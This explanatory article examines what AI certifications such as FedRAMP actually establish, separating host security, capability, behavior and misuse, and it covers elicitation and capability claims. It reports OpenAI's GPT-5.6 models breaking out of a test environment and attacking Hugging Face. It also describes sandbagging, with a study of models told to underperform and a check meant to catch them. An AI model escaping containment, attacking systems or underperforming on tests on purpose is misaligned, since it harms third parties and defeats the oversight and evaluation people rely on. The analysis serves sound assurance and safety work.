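# What AI certification certifies: host security, capability, behavior and misuse

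## What can a certificate for an AI system be about?

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements. It is familiar from food, aircraft and medical devices, and companies use it to show customers that they manage quality or information security in a recognized way. Governments, buyers and insurers now want comparable statements about artificial intelligence. Certification usually arrives late in a field. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, interviewed experts from sectors such as aerospace and nuclear safety for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). In those sectors, certification had consistently been among the last parts of governance to mature.

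A buyer of an AI system may want to know whether the computers running the model are secure, whether the model can do what its seller claims, how it tends to behave, and what harm people could do with it. Each question needs different evidence, and answering one doesn't answer the others. A buyer who is told only that a system is "certified" can't tell which of these questions the certifier answered.

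### Certification and its neighbors

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. This is close to one definition in *Security Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which refers to confidence that a claim "has been or will be achieved". ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, treats past and future claims differently. It reserves "verification" for confirming that claims about past events or existing results are true. For claims about a future use it has a weaker term, "validation", which means confirming only that the claim is plausible. On that reading, an assessor can verify an AI model's score on last month's test but can at most validate a claim about how the model will treat next year's users.

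Certification is one way to give assurance to people who did not see the evidence. The international definition, which Gaia-X's *Certification* reproduces, is third-party attestation. Attestation means issuing a statement, after a decision, that someone has shown that the requirements are met. A note in Gaia-X's *Attestation* adds that the statement carries no legal guarantee by itself. The ISO/IEC vocabulary uses "third party" strictly. An agency that tests a product it means to buy is a second party because it has a user's interest, and a consultant who works under the vendor's control is a first party, like the vendor.

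NIST defines an *authorization to operate* as a senior US federal official's decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals and the nation. An official may authorize a system with known faults or turn down a certified one.

The remaining terms describe work done before anyone issues a statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. It defines evaluation as measuring or characterizing the properties of a system or of the organization behind it. An audit, in its usage, is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's records, technology and claims, and it may include both verification and evaluation. Certification also requires an independent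 body to compare the result with preset criteria and issue a conclusion under its own name. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification and notes that certification becomes licensing once a government requires it before release.

### Five things a certificate has to state

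A certificate that reads "this AI system is secure" gives a buyer nothing to check. In *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on the Chinese word that means both safety and security, Zhao (2026) argues that assurance of an AI system has to specify the claim, the system boundary, the class of risk and the evidence. Zhao's list should also include the period for which the finding holds, because AI systems change so often.

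For example, Brundage and colleagues imagine auditors who test a system for three weeks through its API (the interface through which outside programs send it requests) and then report that they "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

The claim is weaker than "the system cannot assist", since it reports only that testers looked for a way and found none. The boundary is the system behind that interface, which excludes any other version the company runs for its own staff or for special customers. The threat is novel cyberattacks, so the claim doesn't cover fraud or routine hacking. The evidence is three weeks of testing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that such a light audit will miss abilities that appear only after sophisticated elicitation, a serious effort by testers to draw out the most a model can do. The claim gives no period of validity. Brundage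 and colleagues want every audit finding to state its conditions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails, because a conclusion that was accurate when it was made can mislead within days or weeks.

Existing standards supply some of these items. ERA's *Scope of certification*, an entry in the EU railway agency's glossary, gives the international definition for products, processes and services, in which a scope identifies the thing certified, the scheme, and the standard with its publication date. A buyer can learn from the dated standard which rules applied, but not how long the product will keep meeting them. The current vocabulary for software assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), centers on claims supported by argument and evidence. However, the ISO/IEC/IEEE summary excludes the assurance of services operated on an ongoing basis, and many AI products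 are delivered as such services.

Leaving out the threat is the most harmful omission because it is hard to notice. Zhao describes a self-driving car whose makers claim to have a countermeasure for every hazardous situation they identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could change the threshold at which the car perceives an obstacle. The claim would then fail even if the list of hazards were complete. A reviewer who considers only accidents would not ask for evidence about update signatures.

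A claim can also be true but useless. Brundage and colleagues give the example "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could verify without helping anybody. They therefore want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements.

### The four questions

| Question | Thing examined | Source of danger | Typical evidence |
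|---|---|---|---|
| **Host security:** how well do the computers, accounts and data around the model resist theft, tampering and outage? | Servers, networks, accounts, stored data, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Outside attackers, insiders, malicious software, equipment failure | Attempted break-ins by hired testers, records of flaws and repairs, checks that access controls work |
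| **Capability:** can the model do a given task under given conditions? | The model, with stated tools and instructions | Too little skill where the buyer relies on it, or unsuspected skill at something dangerous | Scores on tasks with known answers, together with a record of how hard the testers tried |
| **Behavioral propensity:** how often does the model act in a given way when it could act otherwise? | The model's conduct over a stated range of situations | The model's own tendencies, with no attacker present | Repeated trials in varied situations, logs from real use |
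| **Misuse potential:** what harm could people do with the model? | People with access, the safeguards in their way, and the defenses of their targets | Users who intend harm | Descriptions of likely attackers, attempts to defeat the safeguards, studies of how much the model helps |

Capability and misuse need to be tested on different versions of a model, although both tests examine what the model can be made to do. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors may need access to versions with minimal safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do, and they separately list the deployed version with every safeguard in place. An ordinary user can get less from the deployed version than a score from the minimally safeguarded one suggests. A thief who stole the weights could run them without the safeguards, so the deployed version's refusal rate would understate what the thief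 could do.

The four questions do not divide neatly into "safety" and "security". Zhao borrows a rule of thumb from computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that safety concerns harm a system does to its environment, while security concerns harm the environment does to the system. By this rule, behavior is a safety question and host security is a security question. Misuse fits neither category well, since a person in the environment uses the system to hurt somebody else. Zhao's comparison lists foreseeable misuse as a source of safety risk and misuse as a source of security risk. Capability can contribute to either kind of harm.

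### Models, systems and processes

An AI system consists of a model, which is the trained component, together with its instructions, filters, tools, memory, data sources and user accounts. Two systems can contain the same model and carry quite different risks. After an assessment, a company might switch on a new tool, loosen a filter or reroute some users. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". The model is unchanged, but the assessment's finding no longer applies to the product. Parts that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still contribute to harm once software chains many of its actions together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies.

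Process claims state that a company follows certain procedures, such as testing before each release or reviewing who has access to the weights. The best-known certificates are of this kind. *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum, names the standards for quality management and environmental management as the ones people most often associate with the word. One sentence can combine claims about the process and the system. In another example from Brundage and colleagues, auditors reproduce a company's capability tests and add that they "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Reproducing the tests gives evidence about the system. Confirming the release gate shows only that the company followed its procedure, which may still let a bad system through.

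Brundage and colleagues regard the whole company as the most important unit to audit because any narrower audit can miss serious risks. An auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier internal version runs elsewhere, or find the public interface well defended while the weights sit on a poorly guarded training cluster. The argument is persuasive for judging the danger that a developer poses to the public. But a buyer needs evidence about the specific system they are buying, and a favorable view of the company cannot replace it.

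### A benefits agent

Suppose a public agency buys an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. The agent reads citizens' email and drafts decisions on their benefits, and a caseworker signs each decision. The agency could receive four true claims, each valid until the vendor changes the model, its instructions or its tools. The figures in these claims are invented.

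- **Host security:** during four weeks of attempted break-ins, outside testers found no way to read or alter a case file through the servers, accounts or storage.
- **Capability:** given complete files and the current rules, the agent drafted the correct decision in 970 of 1,000 past cases.
- **Behavior:** when a simulated file lacked a payslip, the agent asked for it and did not invent its contents, in 4,990 of 5,000 trials.
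- **Misuse:** ten testers with ordinary caseworker logins tried for two weeks to make the agent compile a dossier on a person with no open case, and all of them failed.

If only the host security claim is true, nobody breaks in, but the agent could still misapply the income limit in a third of its drafts, make up payslips, and give a caseworker a dossier on a former partner. The security testers would have nothing to report, because every request came from a valid account on a secure server.

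If the agent is capable but lacks the other properties, it still decides complete files correctly. Real files are often incomplete, though, and the agent fills the gaps with invented details. A forgotten administrator password lets a stranger copy the mailbox. The agent's skill at reading case files also makes it better at compiling dossiers.

An agent with only the good behavior always asks for the missing payslip, but it then misreads the figure on it, and the mailbox still leaks. Its care with documents doesn't show how it handles a request for a dossier, and a caseworker might get one by calling the request a fraud inquiry.

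The misuse claim could hold without the others if a strict filter blocked any search outside a caseworker's open files. That filter would not correct bad arithmetic, stop the agent from inventing payslips, or prevent a thief from copying the mailbox directly from storage.

In all four situations, the vendor could truthfully add that it reruns every test before each update. That claim describes the vendor's process, and it can be true even when the results are terrible. An official could also authorize the agent in any of these situations by accepting the risk.

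### Another way to divide the ground

Brundage and colleagues sort by type of harm, proposing that audits cover intentional misuse, unintended system behavior, information security and emergent social phenomena. Intentional misuse corresponds closely to misuse potential. Information security corresponds mostly to host security, but it also includes privacy risks that arise from the model's own behavior. Unintended behavior combines two of the questions above, because it includes accidents caused by inadequate capability as well as those caused by bad tendencies. Combining them makes sense for counting harms, because a claimant who loses a benefit suffers the same harm whether the agent could not read the payslip or chose to invent one. It suits a buyer less well, because the two faults need different tests and different repairs.

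The four questions do not cover emergent social phenomena, the category of harm that grows out of the interaction between people and AI, such as emotional dependence, psychosis that an AI system induces or enables, and the facilitation of self-harm. A lonely person may come to harm over months of conversation with a chatbot even if it is secure, capable, well behaved in each reply and free of malicious users. Evidence about such harm would have to come from following users over time. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, company policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partially cover these harms, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI developers, do not.

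They checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near-harms from AI. It covered every case except those that didn't involve a frontier system (a general-purpose system at most a year behind the best) or didn't cause very significant harm. They deliberately leave out structural risks, such as the gradual loss of human skills. For the benefits agent, that risk matters more than emotional dependence. Caseworkers who sign drafts all day may lose the ability to spot a wrong one, and neither scheme would require anyone to check for this.

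### "Certified" in the mathematical sense

Machine-learning researchers use "certified robustness" to mean a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change a model's output. This guarantee doesn't involve an outside body. Researchers developed it in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model changes its answer.

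For a model that sorts inputs into classes, the certificate is a radius *r* around one input. Any altered input within that distance gets the same label. One common method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise of spread σ to the input many times and counts the labels that come back. Let *p*₁ be a cautious low estimate of the top label's share and *p*₂ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Then

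*r* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.75 and *p*₂ = 0.25, the radius is about 0.34.

The formula does not refer to the correct label, so a useless classifier can earn a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a share of 0.75. It earns a certificate at every point. An input that an attacker has already altered can earn one too, so the certificate does not separate clean inputs from tampered ones. The usual guarantees are also unlikely to cover a rotated image, and they do not cover theft of the model. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to search for adversarial examples.

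If the benefits agent used such a classifier to sort scanned documents, a certificate could establish that faint specks on a payslip will not change the label the classifier gives it, but that label might be wrong even on the clean scan.

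## What does a FedRAMP certification establish about an AI service?

An AI company that wants to sell to US federal agencies usually needs certification from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The program reviews cloud services, which run on the provider's computers and reach customers over the internet. According to the news organization ProPublica, the Obama administration created it to support its 2011 "Cloud First" policy. Before then, each agency vetted services separately. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program.

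Most commercial AI models reach agencies as cloud services, so they go through the same FedRAMP review as email and file storage. The certification gives an agency evidence about host security, but not about capability, behavior or misuse, which FedRAMP does not examine.

### From the provider to the agency

The provider first assembles a certification package, which must describe the service and show, for each relevant requirement, what the provider did and how somebody checked it (FedRAMP, 2026). The provider then hires and pays an independent assessor, recognized by FedRAMP, to examine the service. This independent assessment is typically annual (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP makes the final assessment and grants the certification.

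Even with the certificate, each agency must complete its own authorization to operate before using the service, and that authorization covers one particular use. FedRAMP says an agency official has to consider the information involved, the settings, the connections to other systems and the controls the agency runs itself. It also tells agencies never to authorize a cloud service in isolation. In the benefits example, the official would authorize the whole benefits system, including the mailbox, the case files, the caseworkers' accounts and the agent. FedRAMP adds that the provider's later reports do not replace the agency's own monitoring.

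Whether an agency needs a certified service depends on its data. For example, FedRAMP says its program covers an agency's developers using an AI coding assistant on private code, but not on code that is already public. The assistant could run the same model and introduce the same bug in both cases.

### Types and classes

The current rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, took effect on July 4, 2026. It becomes mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The rulebook offers two types of certification. Rev5, the older type, relies mainly on documented plans, while 20x relies mainly on measured outcomes. A 20x provider sets up automated checks, reports the results against a list of Key Security Indicators, and does not need an agency sponsor. FedRAMP opened 20x to general applications in August 2026 and will accept no new Rev5 applications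 after June 11, 2027.

Each certificate also has a class from A to D. FedRAMP matches the classes to its older labels.

| Class | Closest older label | Where FedRAMP presumes the information is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ready | Pilots, testing and uses with negligible risk |
| B | Low | Most low-impact agency systems |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems |
| D | High | Most systems at any impact level |

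"Impact" here means the damage to an agency if its information leaks, is altered, or becomes unavailable. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice from public leaflets might be part of a low-impact system, because leaking the leaflets would harm no one.

The classes show how much information a provider has agreed to supply, and FedRAMP warns against reading them as security grades. Some providers with excellent security choose Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones. A buyer comparing a Class B chatbot with a Class C chatbot can tell which company has promised to report more, but not which has better-protected servers.

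AI companies are among the early users of the new process. In *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, Will (2026) reported in November that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had earned the first Class C certificate under the full 20x rules. OpenAI's ChatGPT held a Class C certificate from the pilot phase, and Google's Gemini for Government held a Class B certificate. Anthropic had started the process.

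### The Key Security Indicators

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) contains 46 indicators in ten themes. Five of the indicators are optional.

| Theme | Indicators | Example of what a provider has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity education | 1 | It keeps checking that staff training works, including training for high-risk roles |
| Change management | 4 | Automated tests check changes throughout deployment |
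| Cloud architecture | 8 | Machines limit the network traffic they send and accept |
| Identity and access | 6 | Each user or device can reach only the resources it needs |
| Incident response | 3 | Staff review past incidents for patterns they missed |
| Monitoring, logging and auditing | 5 | A central log that resists tampering records events and changes |
| Policy and inventory | 5 | The provider can generate a current inventory of its systems |
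| Recovery planning | 4 | Staff keep testing whether they can restore the service |
| Supply chain risk | 2 | Automatic monitoring picks up flaws in other companies' software |
| Service configuration | 8 | Encryption or another measure protects information from unwanted access |

The 46 indicators are reasonable demands to make of any cloud service, and a payroll program could meet them in much the same way as a chatbot. None concerns the behavior of an AI model. Two of them use the word "model", but only to mean a scheme for deciding who gets access.

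A few indicators come close to covering a model's behavior. One requires providers to use cryptographic methods to confirm that nobody has tampered with their machines and software. If a provider applied this check to a model's weights, it could show that the weights on the server are the ones the company meant to install, but the result would be the same for a model that invents payslips as for one that asks for the missing document. A provider could also add behavioral trials to the automated tests it runs on each change, but the indicator for those tests doesn't require it.

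Access controls can limit the damage from bad behavior. If the benefits agent's account can open only the current claimant's file, the agent cannot leak anyone else's. This protection depends heavily on how the agency sets up the account. The agency also doesn't learn how often the agent would open other files if it could.

Even on host security, many of the indicators describe upkeep more than a level of protection. The words "persistent" or "persistently" appear in 35 of the 46, most often in a requirement to keep reviewing something. For recovery after an outage, providers set their own targets for how soon the service must be restored and how much recent data they can lose, then review whether those targets suit their own business. A provider that can tolerate a two-day outage could meet this indicator with a target that is too slow for an agency that pays benefits every day.

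The evidence that 20x favors also suits servers better than models. FedRAMP defines "deterministic telemetry" as data that comes directly from a system and gives a factual, reproducible observation of it. Providers may not use generative AI to produce it. An encryption setting is easy to observe this way, but testers have to estimate how often an agent invents a payslip from many trials, because the agent may respond differently each time.

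FedRAMP's focus on data continues after certification. It defines a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, which includes whatever the agency and its users supply to the service. If the agent misapplied the income limit but left the claimant's uploaded documents intact, the error would probably not be reportable.

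### NIST's overlays for AI

Nearly every indicator refers to controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. In August 2025, NIST proposed "control overlays" that adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI. These included generative AI assistants, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

An overlay could specify how to protect model weights or restrict an agent's permissions, while the general catalogue's terms are software and accounts. This detail would make the evidence about host security more useful to an AI buyer. It would add much less evidence about capability, behavior or misuse, because the overlays, like the catalogue, are mainly about keeping information confidential, intact and available. An overlay could also require developers to test their models' outputs, but a certificate based on it might support only a claim about the developers'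 process. The current indicators do not refer to the overlays.

### When the provider changes the model

AI companies replace their models often, so an agency may soon be using a model that did not exist when the provider earned its certificate. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) makes the provider responsible for classifying each change. A change that would move the whole service to a different class requires a new assessment. Routine maintenance, such as ordinary patching, requires no notice. Any other significant change is either "transformative" or "adaptive".

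Transformative changes are rare and large. The provider has to send FedRAMP and its agency customers its initial plans at least 30 business days before it starts, and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It has to report again within 5 business days of finishing the work and again within 5 business days of verifying the result. If any of the security decisions need human judgment, it should have an outside assessor review the plan beforehand. For an adaptive change, the provider only has to give notice within 10 business days after finishing.

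In FedRAMP's AI examples, the classification of a change depends on what happens to federal data. Adding models to an already approved AI service is adaptive, as long as the change does not expose federal data to new services. A change is transformative if it adds an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, such as by connecting another company's service or training a model on the agency's data.

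Suppose the vendor of the benefits agent installs a new model that misapplies the income limit in a third of its drafts. The data still goes to the same servers, so the change fits FedRAMP's adaptive example. An agency that decides 500 claims a day could sign 5,000 of the new model's drafts before the vendor's notice was due. If the vendor instead kept the old, accurate model but started sending payslips to another company's AI translation service, the change would fit the transformative example, and the vendor would notify the agency six weeks in advance.

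These rules make sense for host security. New weights on the same server don't by themselves create an account or open a network connection, and a six-week wait for every model would leave agencies with outdated tools. The rules make less sense when a model can run code inside the service. A model that is much better at finding software flaws is harder to contain, even if data flows don't change. A provider could treat such a model as a transformative change, since one of FedRAMP's tests is whether the change alters the service's risk profile. But the provider applies this test to its own product. It has to explain its choice in the notice and keep records that FedRAMP can inspect.

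### GPT-5.6 in government

FedRAMP began to give some AI services priority in August 2025. To qualify, FedRAMP (2025) announced, a service had to offer conversational AI for routine use by federal workers and meet five criteria:

- It had to have features that large organizations expect, such as single sign-on and access rights that depend on a person's role.
- The provider had to guarantee that customers' data would stay separate and protected, and that nothing a model learned from it would leave the customer's environment without permission.
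- At least five major agencies had to want the service, unless the government's council of chief information officers recommended it.
- Agencies had to be able to buy it through a standard GSA contract program.
- The service had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

None of the criteria required anyone to test the service's answers. Demand from five agencies may be an indirect sign of quality, since people tend to ask for tools that work.

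The first service on the priority list was ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its API platform and ChatGPT Enterprise had received 20x authorization at the Moderate level. GPT-5.5 was among the most powerful models then available to agencies.

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9, about ten weeks later. A spokesperson said federal customers got them the next day, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. OpenAI supplied them under its existing certification. The same month, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced of the family, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agencies continued to receive access afterwards, including the Department of Health and Human Services, where several GPT-5.6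 models became available to all staff in late July.

The one-day gap does not show how OpenAI classified the change, because OpenAI could have notified agencies before the public release. Services that already held a certificate also do not have to follow the 2026 change rules until January 2027.

The attack gave agencies a reason to worry about how the models might behave. The FedRAMP certificate applied to the cloud service that OpenAI sells and contained no findings about the models' behavior, so the attack did not contradict it. Some officials may have known more about the models, because OpenAI's limited release in late June had included "engagement with the U.S. government", but the certificate did not describe what that engagement had covered or found.

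FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded to the attack by arguing that companies that cannot quickly fix dangerous flaws should not sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). This is sound advice about host security, especially when AI can attack faster than people can respond. But an agency that wants to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol would attack another system from inside its own network needs evidence about the model.

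The certified service has kept changing since then. By late November 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* listed every flagship GPT model in the commercial API as available to federal API customers. Some features were still missing or different. ChatGPT's web search, for example, used stored copies of pages instead of the live web, so its results could be out of date. This restriction affects capability as well as security. A model's accuracy score on current events, if measured with live search, would not apply to the version federal workers use.

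### The Microsoft approval

A certificate can fail to establish even that the host is secure. In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation of FedRAMP's approval of Government Community Cloud High, a Microsoft suite that includes email and messaging for sensitive government work. The suite went through the program that now certifies AI services, though it was not an AI model.

The Justice Department approved the suite for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor had evaluated it. FedRAMP's review began that April. The reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted and decrypted data moving between servers. They started with the email service, intending to move on to the others. Former reviewers told ProPublica that they never got the detail they needed, even for email. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended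 the process.

A new FedRAMP team restarted the review in 2024 but got through only two of the suite's many services. It found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the suite anyway, on December 26, 2024, because several agencies were already using it and the team thought an authorization with conditions was more worthwhile than a refusal. FedRAMP added a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

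Microsoft disputes much of this criticism. It told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that it had never received the team's negative findings. A former reviewer said that two assessment firms working for Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and Coalfire declined to comment.

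Parts of the story rely on anonymous sources, but ProPublica also read the summary of the team's findings. That summary is the strongest evidence because it shows that FedRAMP granted the authorization even though its own reviewers could not judge the suite's security. The warning was in the cover report of the full package, so an agency that checked only for FedRAMP's approval would have missed it.

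This happened under the older, document-based process. The 20x process may do better, since a general paper about a provider's encryption strategy would be less likely to satisfy an automated check of encryption. But providers still hire their own assessors, and FedRAMP has few people to question the results. ProPublica reported that the program had about two dozen employees left and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade.

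GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to decide whether a service is secure enough, rather than to decide for them. A 2024 White House memorandum had called for an expert program that could analyze and validate providers' security claims. GSA's narrower version leaves more of the work to agencies, many of which lack the staff for it. FedRAMP cites a March 2026 report from the federal inspectors general that describes many cases in which agencies failed to meet their responsibilities for cloud services.

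### FedRAMP's defense

FedRAMP has never claimed to judge AI models. US law defines a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a cloud service has completed the program's process. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people, inside and outside government, took a "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that the whole federal government had accepted the risk of a service.

FedRAMP now calls its decision a "certification" so that nobody confuses it with an agency's authorization to operate. It replaced the Low, Moderate and High labels with classes because those words describe the impact level of an agency's system. In a preview of the new rules, FedRAMP stated that it accepts no risk on behalf of any agency.

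The defense is convincing for AI models, because a program that reviews cloud hosting isn't at fault when a buyer mistakes its certificate for a test of the model. But the new terms may not end the confusion. In late November 2026, OpenAI still described its products as having "FedRAMP Moderate accreditation". The word "certification" can also mislead, since buyers may expect a certified service to have reached a certain level of security, but FedRAMP says that its certification does not determine how secure a provider is.

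The defense also depends on agencies being able to get whatever other evidence they need, which FedRAMP's own rules make harder. FedRAMP (2026) forbids agencies from requiring additional information or materials from a certified service unless the head of the agency, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies may still ask general questions about the certification data. The rule helps spare providers dozens of overlapping security reviews, which was the program's original purpose.

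But suppose the benefits agency wants the results of the vendor's payslip trials. FedRAMP doesn't require those results, so on the rule's plain wording they are additional material. The agency might argue that the rule doesn't apply, since its title mentions only security requirements and the trials test the agent's behavior. It would be safer for a senior official to record why the agency needs the results and to notify FedRAMP. The agency could also run the trials itself.

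## What does a claim about a model's capabilities establish?

If the benefits agency did run its own trials, their value would depend on the claim it wanted to test. Evaluators use the same tests to support two kinds of claim about capability. A buyer needs to know whether a model does a task correctly almost every time, which is a reliability claim. Safety arguments often depend on inability claims, which are claims that a model cannot do a task at all under given conditions, for example that it cannot break into a company's network without human help.

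The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated computer networks on which an AI agent must find and carry out a whole attack by itself. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026, completed the attack on one of these networks in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). All the other models failed every time.

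Mythos Preview took over this network in three of ten attempts. One success would have been enough to refute the claim that it cannot. But the model is far from reliable at this task, and a company that used it to test its defenses would usually get an unfinished attack. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, a 30% chance of success per attempt gives a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of at least one success in ten attempts.

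A success establishes a capability only if it is genuine. A model that guesses on four-option questions will get about a quarter of them right, and it may have seen some of the answers in training. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts.

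Reliability claims need far more evidence. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row, so a perfect score on 300 trials leaves a failure rate of nearly 1% plausible. The result also applies only to cases like those tested. The vendor's agent, which drafted 970 of 1,000 past decisions correctly, may do much worse after a change in the income rules.

### Reliability over many steps

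Small error rates compound when an agent has to take many steps in a row. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, it completes ten steps without an error about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the job. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back to fix it. Errors also tend to cluster. If a few blurry scans caused all the benefits agent's errors, and the agent failed at every step on those files, it would still finish 97% of the files correctly. A buyer needs trials of the whole job because a per-step score doesn't determine how often the job succeeds.

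In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models answer easy questions. They wrote new questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple to explain, familiar, and surprising for an advanced model to fail. Each question became the seed of a family of four close variants, making 544 prompts in all.

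They then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When one success in several tries was enough, they solved every family. When a model had to be right on repeated tries across all four variants, they averaged 86% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. So it would have been false to claim that the best models were unable to solve a given family, and a claim that they could solve it reliably would have failed for about one family in seven.

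The researchers chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often models fail at everyday tasks. The exam also leaves out tools and multi-step work, but its results do show where to look for errors. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. An agency whose agent reads scanned payslips should test it on scans, even if the vendor has excellent results on typed documents.

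*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists robustness and predictability, along with consistency, as parts of reliability. Robustness is how well an agent copes when conditions change, and predictability is whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail. Predictability could matter most to a caseworker. An agent that gets 3% of its drafts wrong but flags nearly all of the wrong ones for review is easier to work with than one that gets 1% wrong and flags none.

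### Elicitation

A failed test supports the claim that a model can't do a task only if the testers gave the model a fair chance to succeed. Testers can sometimes elicit much better results with better instructions, more tools, more attempts or more computing.

McFadyen and colleagues measured it on recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. They let each model use millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. When the record of its work grew too long, the model could replace earlier parts with a summary. It could also submit new answers up to 999 times. The table compares the usual token budget for five benchmarks with the larger one they allowed.

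| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

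The two large gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, they show that a low score can be due more to the token budget than to the model's ability. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on their skill. A score that stopped rising with more tokens would be better evidence of inability, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that other tools or another way of using the tokens might still raise it.

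The right test setup depends on the claim. In half the runs on the five benchmarks, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Attackers often get such feedback automatically, because they can see whether a break-in worked. A caseworker's agent has no one to tell it that the draft is wrong. The researchers also counted a question as solved in the main scores if any submission was right, but a buyer usually sees one answer. In the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last answer.

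A statement that a model "cannot" do something should specify the model version, its tools, its budget, the number of attempts and the feedback it received. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of capability claims in academic papers, proposes a reporting standard that covers the model version and the elicitation method.

### Sandbagging

Even generous elicitation may fail if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Sandbagging could hide a dangerous skill from the tests developers use to decide which safeguards a model needs. Every claim that a model lacks a skill because it failed a test assumes that the model was trying.

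Psychologists have a check for patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 would be very unlikely by chance, and it suggests that the person knows the answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this logic to small language models told to underperform. The models favored answers in particular positions rather than avoiding the right ones, so the check would have missed them. It would also miss a model that scored 40% by imitating a weaker one.

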